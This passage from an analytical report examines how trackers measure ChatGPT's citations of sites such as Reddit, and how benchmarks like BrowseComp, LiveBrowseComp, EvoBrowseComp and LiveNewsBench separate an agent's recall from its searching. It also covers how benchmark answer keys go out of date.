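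Semrush doubts this was the whole cause. Reddit appears in Google's results for roughly 263 million search terms, and for about 90 million of them it ranks in positions 21 to 100. Losing all of those would remove about 34% of Reddit's appearances, but the share of answers citing Reddit fell by 83%. The argument assumes ChatGPT cited high- and low-ranked threads about equally often, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

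The Google explanation also does not easily account for Wikipedia's decline. The share of ChatGPT's answers that cited it fell from roughly 55% to less than 20% in the same weeks, although Wikipedia's articles usually rank near the top of Google's results. Semrush's Sergei Rogulin thinks OpenAI deliberately reduced its dependence on a few heavily cited sites. OpenAI has not confirmed that explanation either.

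### Share of answers and share of citations

Some of the disagreement between trackers comes from the denominator. One tracker reports the share of answers that cite Reddit, while another reports Reddit's citation share, its share of all links. The two are connected:

citation share = share of answers citing the site × (its links per answer that cites it / average links per answer)

Suppose 100 answers contain five links each, and 20 of the answers include one Reddit link. Reddit appears in 20% of the answers but accounts for only 20 of the 500 links, or 4%. If each answer had ten links and the number of Reddit links stayed the same, Reddit would still appear in 20% of the answers, but its share of links would be 2%.

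Semrush's percentages of answers can be roughly converted to percentages of citations. If Semrush put all 230,000 prompts to three AI products every week for 13 weeks, it collected about nine million answers. These contained over 100 million citations, or about 11 per answer. If ChatGPT was typical of the three and linked to Reddit only once in each answer that cited it, 60% of answers corresponds to about 5% of citations, and 10% corresponds to about 1%. The converted 5% is much closer to Profound's 1.8%, and Profound's June baseline can account for some of the remaining difference.

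Promptwatch's *Top ChatGPT Citations by Domain* charts the percentage of responses that cite social platforms, the unit Khan used in 2025. Its *How Did AI Search Engines Use Reddit in January 2026?* (2026) and its figures for August instead give the percentage of citations. The 14% from 2025 and the 3.83% from 2026 have different denominators, so they do not show that Reddit became less prominent between the two falls.

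Journalists and researchers have also confused Reddit's share of citations with the share of responses that cite Reddit. Klonick and DiResta describe the 2025 fall from 10% to 2% as a fall in the share of citations, but Khan reported it as a fall in the share of responses. Gizmodo made the opposite mistake in 2026, reporting that 0.5% of responses cited Reddit when the figure was 0.5% of citations.

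Readers can sometimes infer the denominator from the figures. Databoks, an Indonesian data site, reported in 2025 that Reddit made up 40.1% of "total citations" in a Semrush study, followed by Wikipedia at 26.3%, YouTube at 23.5%, Google at 23.3% and Yelp at 21%. These add up to 134%, which is impossible for shares of one total, so each figure must be the percentage of answers or search results in which the site appeared, where each could cite several sites.

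A change in the number of links per answer can also look like a change in how strongly ChatGPT favours a site. Suppose each link has a 4% chance of leading to Reddit, independently of the others. An answer with ten links then has a 33.5% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of including Reddit, and an answer with five links has an 18.5% chance. If ChatGPT cut its links from ten per answer to five, the share of answers that cite Reddit would fall by nearly half, while Reddit's share of all links would stay the same.

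ChatGPT began citing fewer sources per answer around March 4, 2026, according to Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026). Anyone comparing the share of answers citing Reddit before and after that date would need to account for that decrease.

Trackers also have to decide whether to count answers for which ChatGPT did not search. Promptwatch excludes them. If ChatGPT searched the web for 40% of prompts and cited Reddit in 10% of those answers, Promptwatch would report 10%, but the share of all answers would be 4%. The difference can be large, since Southern reports that most answers to logged-out free users involved no search.

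### How the choice of prompts affects the result

Semrush, Promptwatch and NP Digital all counted answers, so the denominator does not explain why they started at 60%, 14% and 8% respectively. Promptwatch left out answers without a search, which should, if anything, have raised its figure. The most likely remaining cause is that the companies asked about different things. Promptwatch's data cover only the prompts it tracks, and its customers want to know about their own products.

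A similar gap existed before the 2026 fall. Promptwatch put Reddit's share at 3.83% and Ahrefs, a search analytics company, put it at 16.7%, according to 97th Floor, which attributes the gap to different prompts and definitions of a citation. The two figures would be consistent if Promptwatch measured the share of links that went to Reddit, Ahrefs measured the share of answers that cited it, and a typical answer had four or five links. Different prompts could also explain the gap.

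*Answer Bubbles* (2026) shows how much a source's citation rate can depend on the subject of the queries. The system it calls Search GPT cited Wikipedia in 35% of business queries and 74% of music queries. At those rates, Wikipedia's overall rate would be 42.8% for a set with four business queries to every music query, and 66.2% if the proportions were reversed.

The most-cited site can also differ between studies. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* analysed nearly 600,000 citations and found that Fandom, a collection of fan-written encyclopedias about films, games and television, led by a wide margin in Google's AI Mode. Semrush's top five sites for AI Mode included the professional network LinkedIn, which appeared in nearly 15% of answers, but not Fandom. Different question sets could explain this, since entertainment questions would favour Fandom and business questions would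 favour LinkedIn, although the two studies may also differ in their dates and countries. *The Guardian* was the most-cited site for IPPR's news queries.

Dejan (2026) shows clearly how a change of prompts can look like a change in the AI system. Dejan, a search marketing company, recorded 196,692 search queries that OpenAI's models wrote between March 1 and August 25, 2026. It ran short prompts, typically about 24 characters, every day to track how visible certain brands were, and used longer ones, typically around 300 characters, to find out which pages the models cite.

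| Share of queries with the site: operator | Longer prompts | Short prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 6.43% | none asked | 6.43% |
| April 2026 | 6.75% | 0.92% | 2.96% |
| May 2026 | 11.35% | 1.01% | 3.62% |
| June 2026 | 1.07% | 0.04% | 0.25% |

Between March and April, the overall share fell by more than half, but the share for the longer prompts rose slightly. The whole fall came from the short prompts, which Dejan began using on April 21 and which produced about two-thirds of April's queries. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that OpenAI had changed its search.

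The fall from May to June is different because it appears for both kinds of prompts. Dejan switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 around that time. Over the whole period, GPT-5.4 used the operator in 5.32% of its queries and GPT-5.5 in 0.15%. This comparison is imprecise because the models did not get exactly the same mixture of prompts, but a change of mixture alone could not lower both columns.

Dejan found no jump on August 8, when none of its 371 queries used the operator. Dejan suggests that its result differs from Promptwatch's because of the prompts or because it used OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers, instead of the ChatGPT website. The model is another likely reason. All of Dejan's August queries came from GPT-5.5, while Willison links the jump in ChatGPT to the introduction of GPT-5.6, so Dejan could not have observed behavior specific to the newer model.

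### Separating the model from the search layer

When a developer releases a new model, it may change the search layer at the same time. A comparison of citations before and after the release then mixes the effects of both changes with any change in the web itself. The fall in Reddit's share in August 2026 is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.6 is less likely than GPT-5.5 to cite Reddit when given the same search results.

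A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same prompts on the same days, with the same search tool and instructions. Suppose Reddit's share of citations was 4% before a release and 0.5% after it. If both models now cite Reddit at 0.5%, the search layer or the web must have changed, and that change is enough to explain the fall. If the old model still cites it at 4% and the new one at 0.5%, the difference comes from the model. A share between 0.5% and 4% for the old model would point to both causes.

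The evaluator would also need to run each model several times, because the same prompt can produce different searches and links. Two runs of the old model on the same day would show how much Reddit's share varies by chance. The result should include the share of answers that cite Reddit, the share of all citations that go to Reddit, and the average number of links per answer.

Saving the search queries, the pages returned and the final citations would help to locate the cause. If the new model writes different queries, its searches may not return the Reddit threads that the old one found. If identical queries return different pages on different days, the search layer or the web has changed. If both models receive the same pages and only the old one cites Reddit, they select sources differently. Trackers that record only the final links cannot distinguish between these causes.

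Outsiders can run part of this test through OpenAI's API, where they can choose the model. Dejan used GPT-5.4 until June 8 and GPT-5.5 from May 20, so it had access to both for almost three weeks. Giving both models the same prompts on the same days would have removed differences in the prompts and in the web. Dejan also describes, but did not run, a test that gives the same prompts to the API and the ChatGPT website on the same day. If both used the same model, that test would show how far API results apply to ordinary users.

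An evaluator can ensure that every model uses the same search tool by supplying one, as FACTS did with Brave Search. This isolates the model but measures the finished product less well, since ChatGPT's users get OpenAI's own search. A developer could run a more complete comparison by testing both the old and new models with each of the old and new search tools. Outsiders usually can't, because they lose access to the old search tool when the company replaces it.

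A company's older models can sometimes provide a partial substitute. When the number of sources per answer fell in March 2026, Promptwatch saw the decline at about the same time in all of ChatGPT's models, not just the newly released GPT-5.3. A new model's weights cannot affect another model's answers, so the more likely cause is a shared change in search or in the instructions. The same check for August would require Reddit's citation share for each model, but Promptwatch's published average combines them.

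ChatGPT's links can change without much change in its answers. According to Bernstein, Petra Labs found that ChatGPT kept mentioning mostly the same brands in August, even though it linked to different sites. Mohanadasan had earlier compared brands that ChatGPT named in its first search query with brands that appeared only in the search results. The first group appeared in 68.9% of the final answers and the second in 2.1%. The model's memory may not explain the whole gap, because well-known brands are more likely to be in the first group and may also deserve recommendation more often. Still, the gap suggests that ChatGPT often picks candidates before it retrieves any page. If so, its citations are weak evidence of where its recommendations came from.

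## Old and recent questions for search agents: BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp

A search agent is a language model that runs a series of web searches, opens pages and decides after each step what to look for next. An agent can score well on a test of search even if it settles on an answer before reading any page, as ChatGPT seems to do with brands. Search agents can answer from memory many of the questions in BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. LiveBrowseComp is meant to prevent this by using questions about recent facts.

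### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote them to be hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers. They also confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not solve the questions.

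The trainers started with a known answer, such as the name of a school, and collected details that are each too common to identify it. One question asks for a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues. Many schools fit one of these clues, but only one fits them all. Finding the answer may require checking a great many candidates, but a few searches can confirm it once someone has the right name in mind.

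This makes grading easy, but it also lets a model that guesses the right school search for it by name, check it against the clues and answer without the difficult step of finding it from the clues. The facts behind the questions are also fixed and often decades old, so each new generation of models has had another chance to learn them.

### How much agents recall

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first measured recall on BrowseComp by giving six models four tries at every question with all tools switched off. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lowest of the six, got 20.4%.

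This measure, called pass@4, is more generous than ordinary accuracy. MiniMax's average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it answered each of those questions correctly on only one of its four tries, to 44.5%, if it was right every time. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when uncertain. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for DeepSeek V4 Pro but let the Kimi and GLM models reason at length. The figures show that recall is common, but they don't reliably show which model recalls most.

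Recall can change which of two models looks like the better searcher. With search switched on, MiniMax reached a pass@4 of 73.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 69.8%. Suppose that each model still gets every question it could answer without search. The share of the remaining questions that it solves by searching is then

share solved by searching = (score with search − closed-book score) / (100 − closed-book score)

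For MiniMax this is 28.5 / 55.5, or 51%, and for DeepSeek it is 49.4 / 79.6, or 62%, so the order reverses. The comparison is still not quite fair, because the remaining questions differ between the models and MiniMax's may be harder. Using only the questions that neither model could recall would solve this.

*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model collects evidence and another writes the final answer. Without any evidence, DeepSeek's model answered 36.65% of 3,869 questions from existing search benchmarks exactly right, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen to write the answers so that the results would depend more on the evidence and less on the model's prior knowledge.

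For its second test, *LiveBrowseComp* used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of pages, and removed every page that supported a correct answer. The agents could still search, but only irrelevant or misleading pages remained. Average pass@4 across six models was 26.1% without search and 6.2% when the agents searched the remaining pages. MiniMax fell 36.5 points to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

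The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and drop correct guesses when they find no confirmation. But an agent that finds no trace of its guess in what looks like the whole web has some reason to doubt it. The prompts also differed, as the closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the usual search prompt asked for a rigorous investigation based on credible sources. The test therefore shows that agents easily give up a recalled answer, but not how often they depend on one when the right pages are available.

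The agents' search logs give more direct evidence on that. For each query, the researchers traced whether its key information had first appeared in a retrieved page or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in the later rounds. When a supporting page appeared, the four models with published figures used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Some queries were probably sensible deductions from the clues, so these shares overstate recall, but they show that retrieved pages often had little influence on what the agents did next.

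### A benchmark of recent facts

LiveBrowseComp, released in May 2026, has 335 questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the set was built. The questions start from events in six public databases: GDELT (world news), TMDB (film and television), RAWG (video games), the US National Vulnerability Database (security flaws in software), TheSportsDB (matches) and the US Geological Survey's earthquake records.

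*LiveBrowseComp* applies three filters to these events. The first removes events whose main facts were available more than 90 days earlier. The second favors obscure events, because later rounds of training can add widely reported news to a model within days. A film, for example, gains points for having few ratings and no box-office revenue. For news, a language model rates how famous and important each story is. The third filter removes answers that may still change, such as box-office totals and league standings. Together, the filters cut 459,000 news articles to about 1,000.

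The second filter favors obscurity in only some databases. Earthquakes gain points for greater magnitude, and matches for being finals or drawing more than 50,000 spectators, so the set probably includes some fairly prominent events.

Trained annotators then turned the events into questions. One question is based on an eight-minute film from March 2026, *Where do I go from Here?* It asks for the film's title and gives clues about its theme and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method of the 1970s. Three other people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. They also dropped questions that could be answered from older pages alone.

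A question with recent clues can have an old answer. One question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026, but the answer is 2020, the year a similar flaw occurred in an email marketing tool. An agent needs recent information to follow the clues, but it may already know the old fact needed for the last step.

The filters largely removed recall as a source of correct answers. Without search, all eleven models scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four tries.

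| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Points lost | Place among 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 1st → 2nd |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 | 2nd → 1st |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 4th → 7th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 5th → 4th |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 | 7th → 5th |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 9th → 11th |
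| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 | 11th → 6th |

The abstract gives the fall as roughly 25–40 points, but the scores show falls of 13.8 to 35.8 points. Both DeepSeek models lost less than 25 points.

GPT 5.4's lead over Seed 2.0 on LiveBrowseComp amounts to about six questions, so the change in first place may be due to chance. The change between GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2 is much larger. GLM led by 16.6 points on BrowseComp but trailed by 3.7 points on LiveBrowseComp.

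The gap between the best and worst open models also shrank, from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp. The researchers see this as a sign that differences in knowledge no longer count, but all the scores fell, and the gap did not shrink in relative terms. The best open model scored 1.32 times as much as the worst on BrowseComp and 1.37 times as much on LiveBrowseComp.

### Whether lost recall explains the fall

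The researchers attribute the lower scores to the loss of recall. Their main evidence that the new questions are not simply harder is a test of human performance. A separate group of annotators tried questions from both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time.

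This makes it unlikely that the new questions are much harder in general, but they could still be harder for agents. A person can sort a film database by date or look at a picture, while these agents received a text summary of each page they opened. The agents also relied on a single search service, and *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that a different index might give different results.

LiveBrowseComp differs from BrowseComp in its sources as well as its dates. BrowseComp's questions range over history, politics and geography, while LiveBrowseComp's start from databases of films, games, matches, earthquakes and software flaws. A model that is bad at interpreting security records will do badly on questions about software flaws, whatever their date. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could use the same six databases to write a matching set of questions about events in an earlier year,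 such as 2015. If agents did much better on the 2015 questions than on the recent ones, the date would be the likely cause. If they did about equally badly on both, the change of sources would explain more of the fall in scores.

Model rankings differ by category, so the overall ranking depends on the source mix. GLM 5.0 came tenth overall but had the highest score of any model on entertainment, at 52.1%. Kimi K2.5 scored 66.7% on sports, well ahead of GPT 5.4 at 46.0%. DeepSeek v3.2 led GLM 5.1 by 9.0 points on science and technology but trailed it by 13.5 on sports. In a test of only these two subjects, GLM 5.1 would score higher if sports made up more than 40% of the questions.

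The published figures do not clearly show that the models that recalled the most also lost the most, as they should have if lost recall explained the fall. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, MiniMax had a closed-book pass@4 of 44.5% and GLM 5.1 only 23.3%, yet GLM lost slightly more points on the new set. Kimi K2.5 recalled the least of the six models in that test, 19.7%, and still lost 30.1 points. Differences in closed-book settings may hide a real relationship, and six models are a small sample.

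ExploitBench, a software security test, allows a comparison of older and recent questions on the same subject. It measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen the older flaws, so it built a version from flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%. A change of subject cannot explain the lower scores, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. The announcement gives no measure of difficulty like the human solve rates for LiveBrowseComp.

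### How much the ranking changed

*LiveBrowseComp* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between the eleven models' rankings on BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. The correlation is 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese benchmark of the same kind that also uses old facts. The paper takes the difference as evidence that rankings on old questions do not carry over reliably to recent ones.

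Eleven models are too few to measure either correlation precisely. A standard approximation converts a correlation ρ to

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With eleven models the standard error is 0.354. For ρ = 0.74, z is 0.95, and the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.64. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.25 and 0.93. For ρ = 0.87, the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.97. The two overlap widely.

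Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, especially as both correlations involve the same models. Leaving out one model is more informative. BrowseComp's correlation with LiveBrowseComp, recalculated from the published scores, rises from 0.77 to 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. Its correlation with the Chinese benchmark stays at about 0.86, so among the other ten models, BrowseComp scores predict the ranking on recent questions slightly better than on old Chinese ones.

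DeepSeek v3.2's scores on the old benchmarks are also in some doubt. *LiveBrowseComp* gives them as 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, and states that all models ran in the same set-up. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same two figures, taken from developers' own reports. Seed 2.0's 77.3% also matches the score published by its developer, ByteDance, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard.

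For other models, the developers' figures are much higher than those in the comparison. OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4 (against 72.1%), and Google reported 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (against 67.0%). One likely reason is that many developers let an agent summarise or discard earlier steps when its working memory fills up, which LiveBrowseComp did not allow. Steel.dev lists BrowseComp scores of 78.6% and 69.0% for two runs of the same Qwen3.5 model that differed only in how the agent managed its memory.

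If the BrowseComp scores of DeepSeek v3.2 and Seed 2.0 came from their developers, the two columns differ in both questions and set-up for those models. Since DeepSeek v3.2 accounts for most of the change in ranking, rerunning it on BrowseComp in the shared set-up would be a useful check that takes little work.

### A second set of recent questions

EvoBrowseComp, released a month after LiveBrowseComp, also aims to make BrowseComp-style questions that models cannot answer from memory. It has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, spread evenly over nine subject areas. Three AI agents, all based on DeepSeek-V3.2, search the live web, check the facts and assemble the questions. Wang and colleagues require the answer itself, not just a clue, to rest on information from January 1, 2026 or later.

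The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions with search and 9.0% without. Four of the tested models also appear in LiveBrowseComp, where they rank in the opposite order.

| Accuracy with search (%) | LiveBrowseComp | EvoBrowseComp (English) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.3 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.6 | 23.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 28.5 | 39.2 |

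Both benchmarks use facts from about the same period, so the date window does not explain the reversal. They differ in their sources, how their questions were written, and the limits they set on agents. LiveBrowseComp allowed 250 steps, while EvoBrowseComp allowed only 40 tool calls. The tighter limit hurt DeepSeek's two V4 models badly. At its highest reasoning setting, V4 Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%.

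Wang and colleagues also compare three models' scores on the new English set with their published BrowseComp scores. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 51.4% on BrowseComp to 23.0% on the new set, GLM-5 from 62.0% to 39.2%, and Qwen3.5 from 69.0% to 42.0%. The order stayed the same, which shows that removing recall does not have to change a ranking, though three models are very little evidence.

### Recent news instead of obscure facts

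Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) based the questions in *LIVENEWSBENCH* on major news. They started with Wikipedia's daily summaries of current events and searched about 100 approved news outlets for articles published from three days before each event to eleven days after it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote questions that required information from more than one article. The test set covers November and December 2025 and has 340 questions. A researcher checked 200 of them by hand, and the main results are for those 200.

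In a shared set-up that allowed five searches and five page visits, accuracy on LiveNewsBench ranged from 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning. Without search, nine of the models scored between 3.5% and 21.5%. Scores without search were far higher on FreshQA, an older benchmark whose questions stay the same while its answers are updated. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 20.5% on LiveNewsBench.

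A closed-book score of 20% on events after a model's training is higher than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned their way to the correct answers. When asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a dock in Venezuela, for example, many inferred that it was the CIA. Such guesses are easier when an event involves well-known people and institutions. This suggests that the scores below 2% on LiveBrowseComp come partly from its obscure subjects and more elaborate questions, and not only from the dates.

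GPT-5.2 had the highest closed-book score, 21.5%, but with search it scored 74.0%, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and both versions of DeepSeek V3.2. Someone who chose a search agent by closed-book score would therefore have missed the best one for this test.

Even without much recall, the scores depend on tool-call formatting and the search system as well as search skill. Kimi K2 Thinking requested its tools in the wrong format on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for the leading models, and scored 48.0%. GPT-5.2's score rose from 74.0% to 90.0% when it used OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 40.0% with Anthropic's. The companies' services did not have to keep to the same number of searches, so these changes do not show which search engine is better.

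The number of searches allowed also affected the ranking. With one search per question, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 tied for first at 62.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning scored 48.5%. With five, DeepSeek led GPT-5.2 by more than ten points. Some of DeepSeek's improvement came from staying within the limit more often, because the open models tended to exceed the one-search limit, which counted as failing the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with more searches, dropping from 82.0% with five to 67.0% with seven.

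### How a recent set grows old

Questions about the last 90 days are recent only for models whose training ended before that period. LiveBrowseComp's window had closed by May 2026, when the benchmark came out. Anthropic's October line-up has June 2026 cutoffs, so LiveBrowseComp's questions cover a period before those cutoffs, just as BrowseComp's did for the eleven models in the comparison. The closed-book scores below 2% may therefore not hold for newer models.

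The change will probably be gradual, because pages about obscure events accumulate slowly and a model's effective cutoff for a film database may be earlier than its stated cutoff. Each new model may learn a few more of the answers.

Suppose an agent knows none of the answers at first and scores 35% by searching. Its successor searches no better but can recall 20% of the answers. If it answers those from memory and finds 35% of the rest, it scores 20 + 0.8 × 35 = 48%. The 13-point gain comes entirely from later training data, but it looks like progress in searching. A rival with an earlier cutoff would seem to have fallen behind.

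This may already be starting to happen with EvoBrowseComp. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 6.0% of the English questions and 8.8% of the Chinese ones, while the newer Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% and 14.0%. The English increase is only about 12 questions, and better guessing could also explain it.

Wang and colleagues plan to update the set once a year. They will test the best available models on the questions without web tools, remove those that most of the models can answer, and write new ones about later events. Questions that only one or two models can answer from memory will stay in the set, and those distort a comparison the most. Removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without search would be stricter but would shrink the set faster.

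Scores on BrowseComp have meanwhile risen close to the maximum. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. As of October 2026, the top entry on Steel.dev's leaderboard, at 92.2%, is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs four agents in parallel. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so scores at this level have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the order of the top few models is uncertain. The scores also do not measure how much the newest models recall. Publishing a closed-book score beside each BrowseComp score would help show this and would require no new questions.

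Renewing a benchmark more often keeps recall from memory low. Zhang and colleagues have committed to renewing LiveNewsBench every quarter. Questions from the latest two months of news form the test set, and older questions go into the training and development sets. Building the first release cost about $700.

*OKBENCH* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a system that writes some 2,000 questions from the previous 24 hours of news for about $4. Because anyone can generate a new set, each set has a signature that records the date, the model that wrote the questions and its settings. Two scores are comparable only if their signatures match. Here too, new articles can lead to questions about old facts. One question from February 2025 asked in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was 1957.

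Renewing a benchmark's questions also makes progress harder to track. Suppose a company's old model scored 60% on the winter edition of a news benchmark and its new model scores 70% on the spring edition. If the old model would have scored 68% on the spring edition, eight of the ten points come from easier questions. Testing the old model on the spring edition would reveal this, provided that the company still offers that model and that both models' training ended before the events the questions cover.

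## Fixed questions on a changing web

A static benchmark makes it easier to compare an old model with a new one, because both answer the same questions. But its scores can still drift over time as gold answers become outdated, supporting pages change, and copies of the answers spread online.

### Gold answers that expire

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated the answer keys of five popular factual benchmarks were. They tested eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024, all small or old by 2026 standards.

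A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. On July 18 and 19, 2025, an automated system searched the web for the current answer to each one. The researchers could then compare the gold answer, the current answer and the model's answer. Their three measures are all calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

dataset drift score = share of questions where the gold answer differs from the current answer

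evaluation misleading rate = share where the model gives the current answer and the gold answer is different

temporal alignment gap = share where the model gives the current answer − share where it gives the gold answer

For example, the benchmark SelfAware includes a question about which country has the most people. The gold answer is China, but by 2025 the correct answer was India. This question raises the drift score whatever the model answers. A model that answers "India" gets no credit, which raises both the misleading rate and the alignment gap. A model that answers "China" gets credit for an outdated fact, which lowers the gap. A model that answers "Brazil" matches neither the gold answer nor the current one, and changes neither the misleading rate nor the gap.

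| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini | Alignment gap for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | +7.6 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% (doubtful) | 17.1% | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% (doubtful) | 24.1% | +13.0 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | +15.6 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | +14.9 |

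The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably copying errors. To two decimal places, they are the same as Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on those questions when measured against the current answers. GPT-4o-mini's results also contradict them. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of BoolQ questions. That total consists of 17.11% where the gold answer was different and 60.67% where it was the same, so at most 39% of the gold answers can be outdated.

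On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's response matched only the current answer 24.06% of the time and only the gold answer 11.02%. The current and gold answers differ in all of these cases, so the drift score should be at least 35%. A language model judged which answers matched, and its mistakes could explain a discrepancy of about a point, but not one this large.

Outdated answers are a much smaller share of a whole benchmark. One peer reviewer calculated that they make up 0.8% of TriviaQA and 7.2% of TruthfulQA. Jiang and colleagues replied that such figures understate the bias, which arises only on time-sensitive questions. But the reviewer's figures are more relevant to someone reading an overall score. Replacing the old answers with current ones would raise GPT-4o-mini's overall score by about 0.2 points on TriviaQA and 3.1 points on TruthfulQA.

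The effect on comparisons can be larger, because an old answer key favours models that give older facts. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.1% with the original key. With current answers, Qwen led by 63.8% to 57.6%. Across all of BoolQ, updating these answers would change the gap between the two models by about 2.4 points.

### How reliable the updated answers are

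Reviewers objected that language models did most of the work of selecting questions, finding current answers and comparing them, with limited human checking. Three experts checked 105 of the answers found by search and judged 89.5% correct. An error in the search usually makes the gold answer look outdated when it isn't. If every such error did so, the true drift would be

true drift = (measured drift − error rate) / (1 − error rate)

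Correcting for a search error rate of 10.5% lowers TriviaQA's drift from 37.1% to about 30%, and SelfAware's from 28.3% to about 20%. Search errors therefore inflate the measured drift but probably don't account for most of it.

Other weaknesses are harder to correct for. In a check of 150 questions, the selection step found every time-sensitive question, but about one in six of the questions it selected were not time-sensitive. The search system also instructed the model to accept information that was not the most recent, as long as it gave a reasonable answer. An old page could therefore confirm an outdated gold answer and make the drift look smaller than it is.

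GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B had relatively high misleading rates on all five benchmarks, but they had also extracted the current answers from the search results. Where a page was unclear, they may have supplied the answer they would have given without it, and then been marked correct for repeating that answer in the test. Extracting the answers with a model that was not being tested would avoid this problem.

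The drift score also counts gold answers that were wrong from the start. One BoolQ question asks whether you have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the gold answer is yes. Jiang and colleagues call this outdated because people can now watch for free with adverts. But the passage supplied with the question describes ITV Hub+, an optional subscription that removes the adverts, which suggests that the basic service was already free.

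Updating an answer key is cheap. Searching for current answers to the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions cost $49.53. Benchmark maintainers could run such a search regularly and have people check only the answers that seem to have changed.

### When the supporting pages move

A gold answer can remain correct while the pages that support it move elsewhere. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied this with 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They stored ten related code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. During that year, the LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628.

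The test breaks the original Stack Overflow answers into 640 key facts. Cohere's Command A, a language model, judged which documents supported each fact. All but one fact still had support in 2025, because other repositories covered what LangChain had removed. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, while the share from LlamaIndex, a competing project, rose from 16.1% to 22.6%.

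Because the key facts come from the old answers, the supporting documents show that those answers are still documented somewhere, but not that they still work. For example, the largest source of supporting documents in 2025 for a question about a LangChain import error was LlamaIndex. Code from another project may explain the general method without fixing the error.

Kuissi and colleagues also ranked 14 search systems on both snapshots. When they scored the systems by the share of relevant documents among the first 50 results, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.978, and only one of the 91 pairs of systems changed order. When they scored the systems by how many key facts the first 20 results covered, tau was 0.692, and 14 pairs changed order. BGE rose from ninth to joint fourth by that measure. A ranking that is stable by one measure may therefore not be stable by the other.

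### When the same work is judged later

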